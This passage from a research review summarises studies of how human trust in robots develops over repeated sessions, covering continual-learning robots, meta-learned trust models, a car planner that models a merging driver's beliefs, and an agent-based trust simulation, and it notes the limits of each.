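Laboratory studies with several sessions come closer to measuring beliefs. In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), people taught a robot over five sessions and rated their trust in its competence from 1 to 5. One version learned by fine-tuning, a method in which new lessons tend to overwrite old ones. People trusted this version significantly less in every later session than in the first, and their ratings averaged 1.88 over all five. Ratings averaged 2.86 for a version designed to keep what it had learned. People therefore noticed when a robot kept losing abilities, though the ratings do not show whether they knew which ones it had lost.

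*Fast Adaptation with Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Trust Modelling in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) reports a four-session study in which two groups of 12 participants rated how much they trusted the robot and how much they thought it trusted them. The groups differed significantly in how their trust in the robot developed, but not in how their sense of being trusted developed. Both ratings came from the participants, so neither shows whether the robot had an accurate view of them.

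*Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning program that controls a car as it repeatedly merges in front of the same driver. The program separates the driver's momentary strategy, such as speeding up to close a gap, from the driver's belief about whether the car is assertive or likely to give way, which changes slowly over repeated encounters. The program's estimate of that belief usually drifts a little at each step, with a small chance of a complete reset, so it never becomes too certain to revise.

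In a user study, people trusted this car significantly more than cars that kept their influence by being unpredictable, and it merged about as well. But the driver's belief was about how the car would behave, not what it could do. The car was also programmed to make the driver yield, whereas an assistive robot is supposed to serve the person's goal.

Simulations can cover much longer periods, but they show what follows from assumptions about trust, not how people behave. In Kalluri (2026), *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, simulated people trusted the robot most in the scenario where 33.4% of tasks succeeded, and least in the scenario where the team was most productive. Real teams might show the same pattern, so trust may be a poor measure of how well a team works. But the model differs from the human data on a basic point, which is whether failures or successes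 change trust more. In the meta-analysis that Kalluri uses as a benchmark, failures lowered trust about 1.5 times as much as successes raised it. In the simulation, the ratio was 0.07 to 0.55, so successes had the larger effect.
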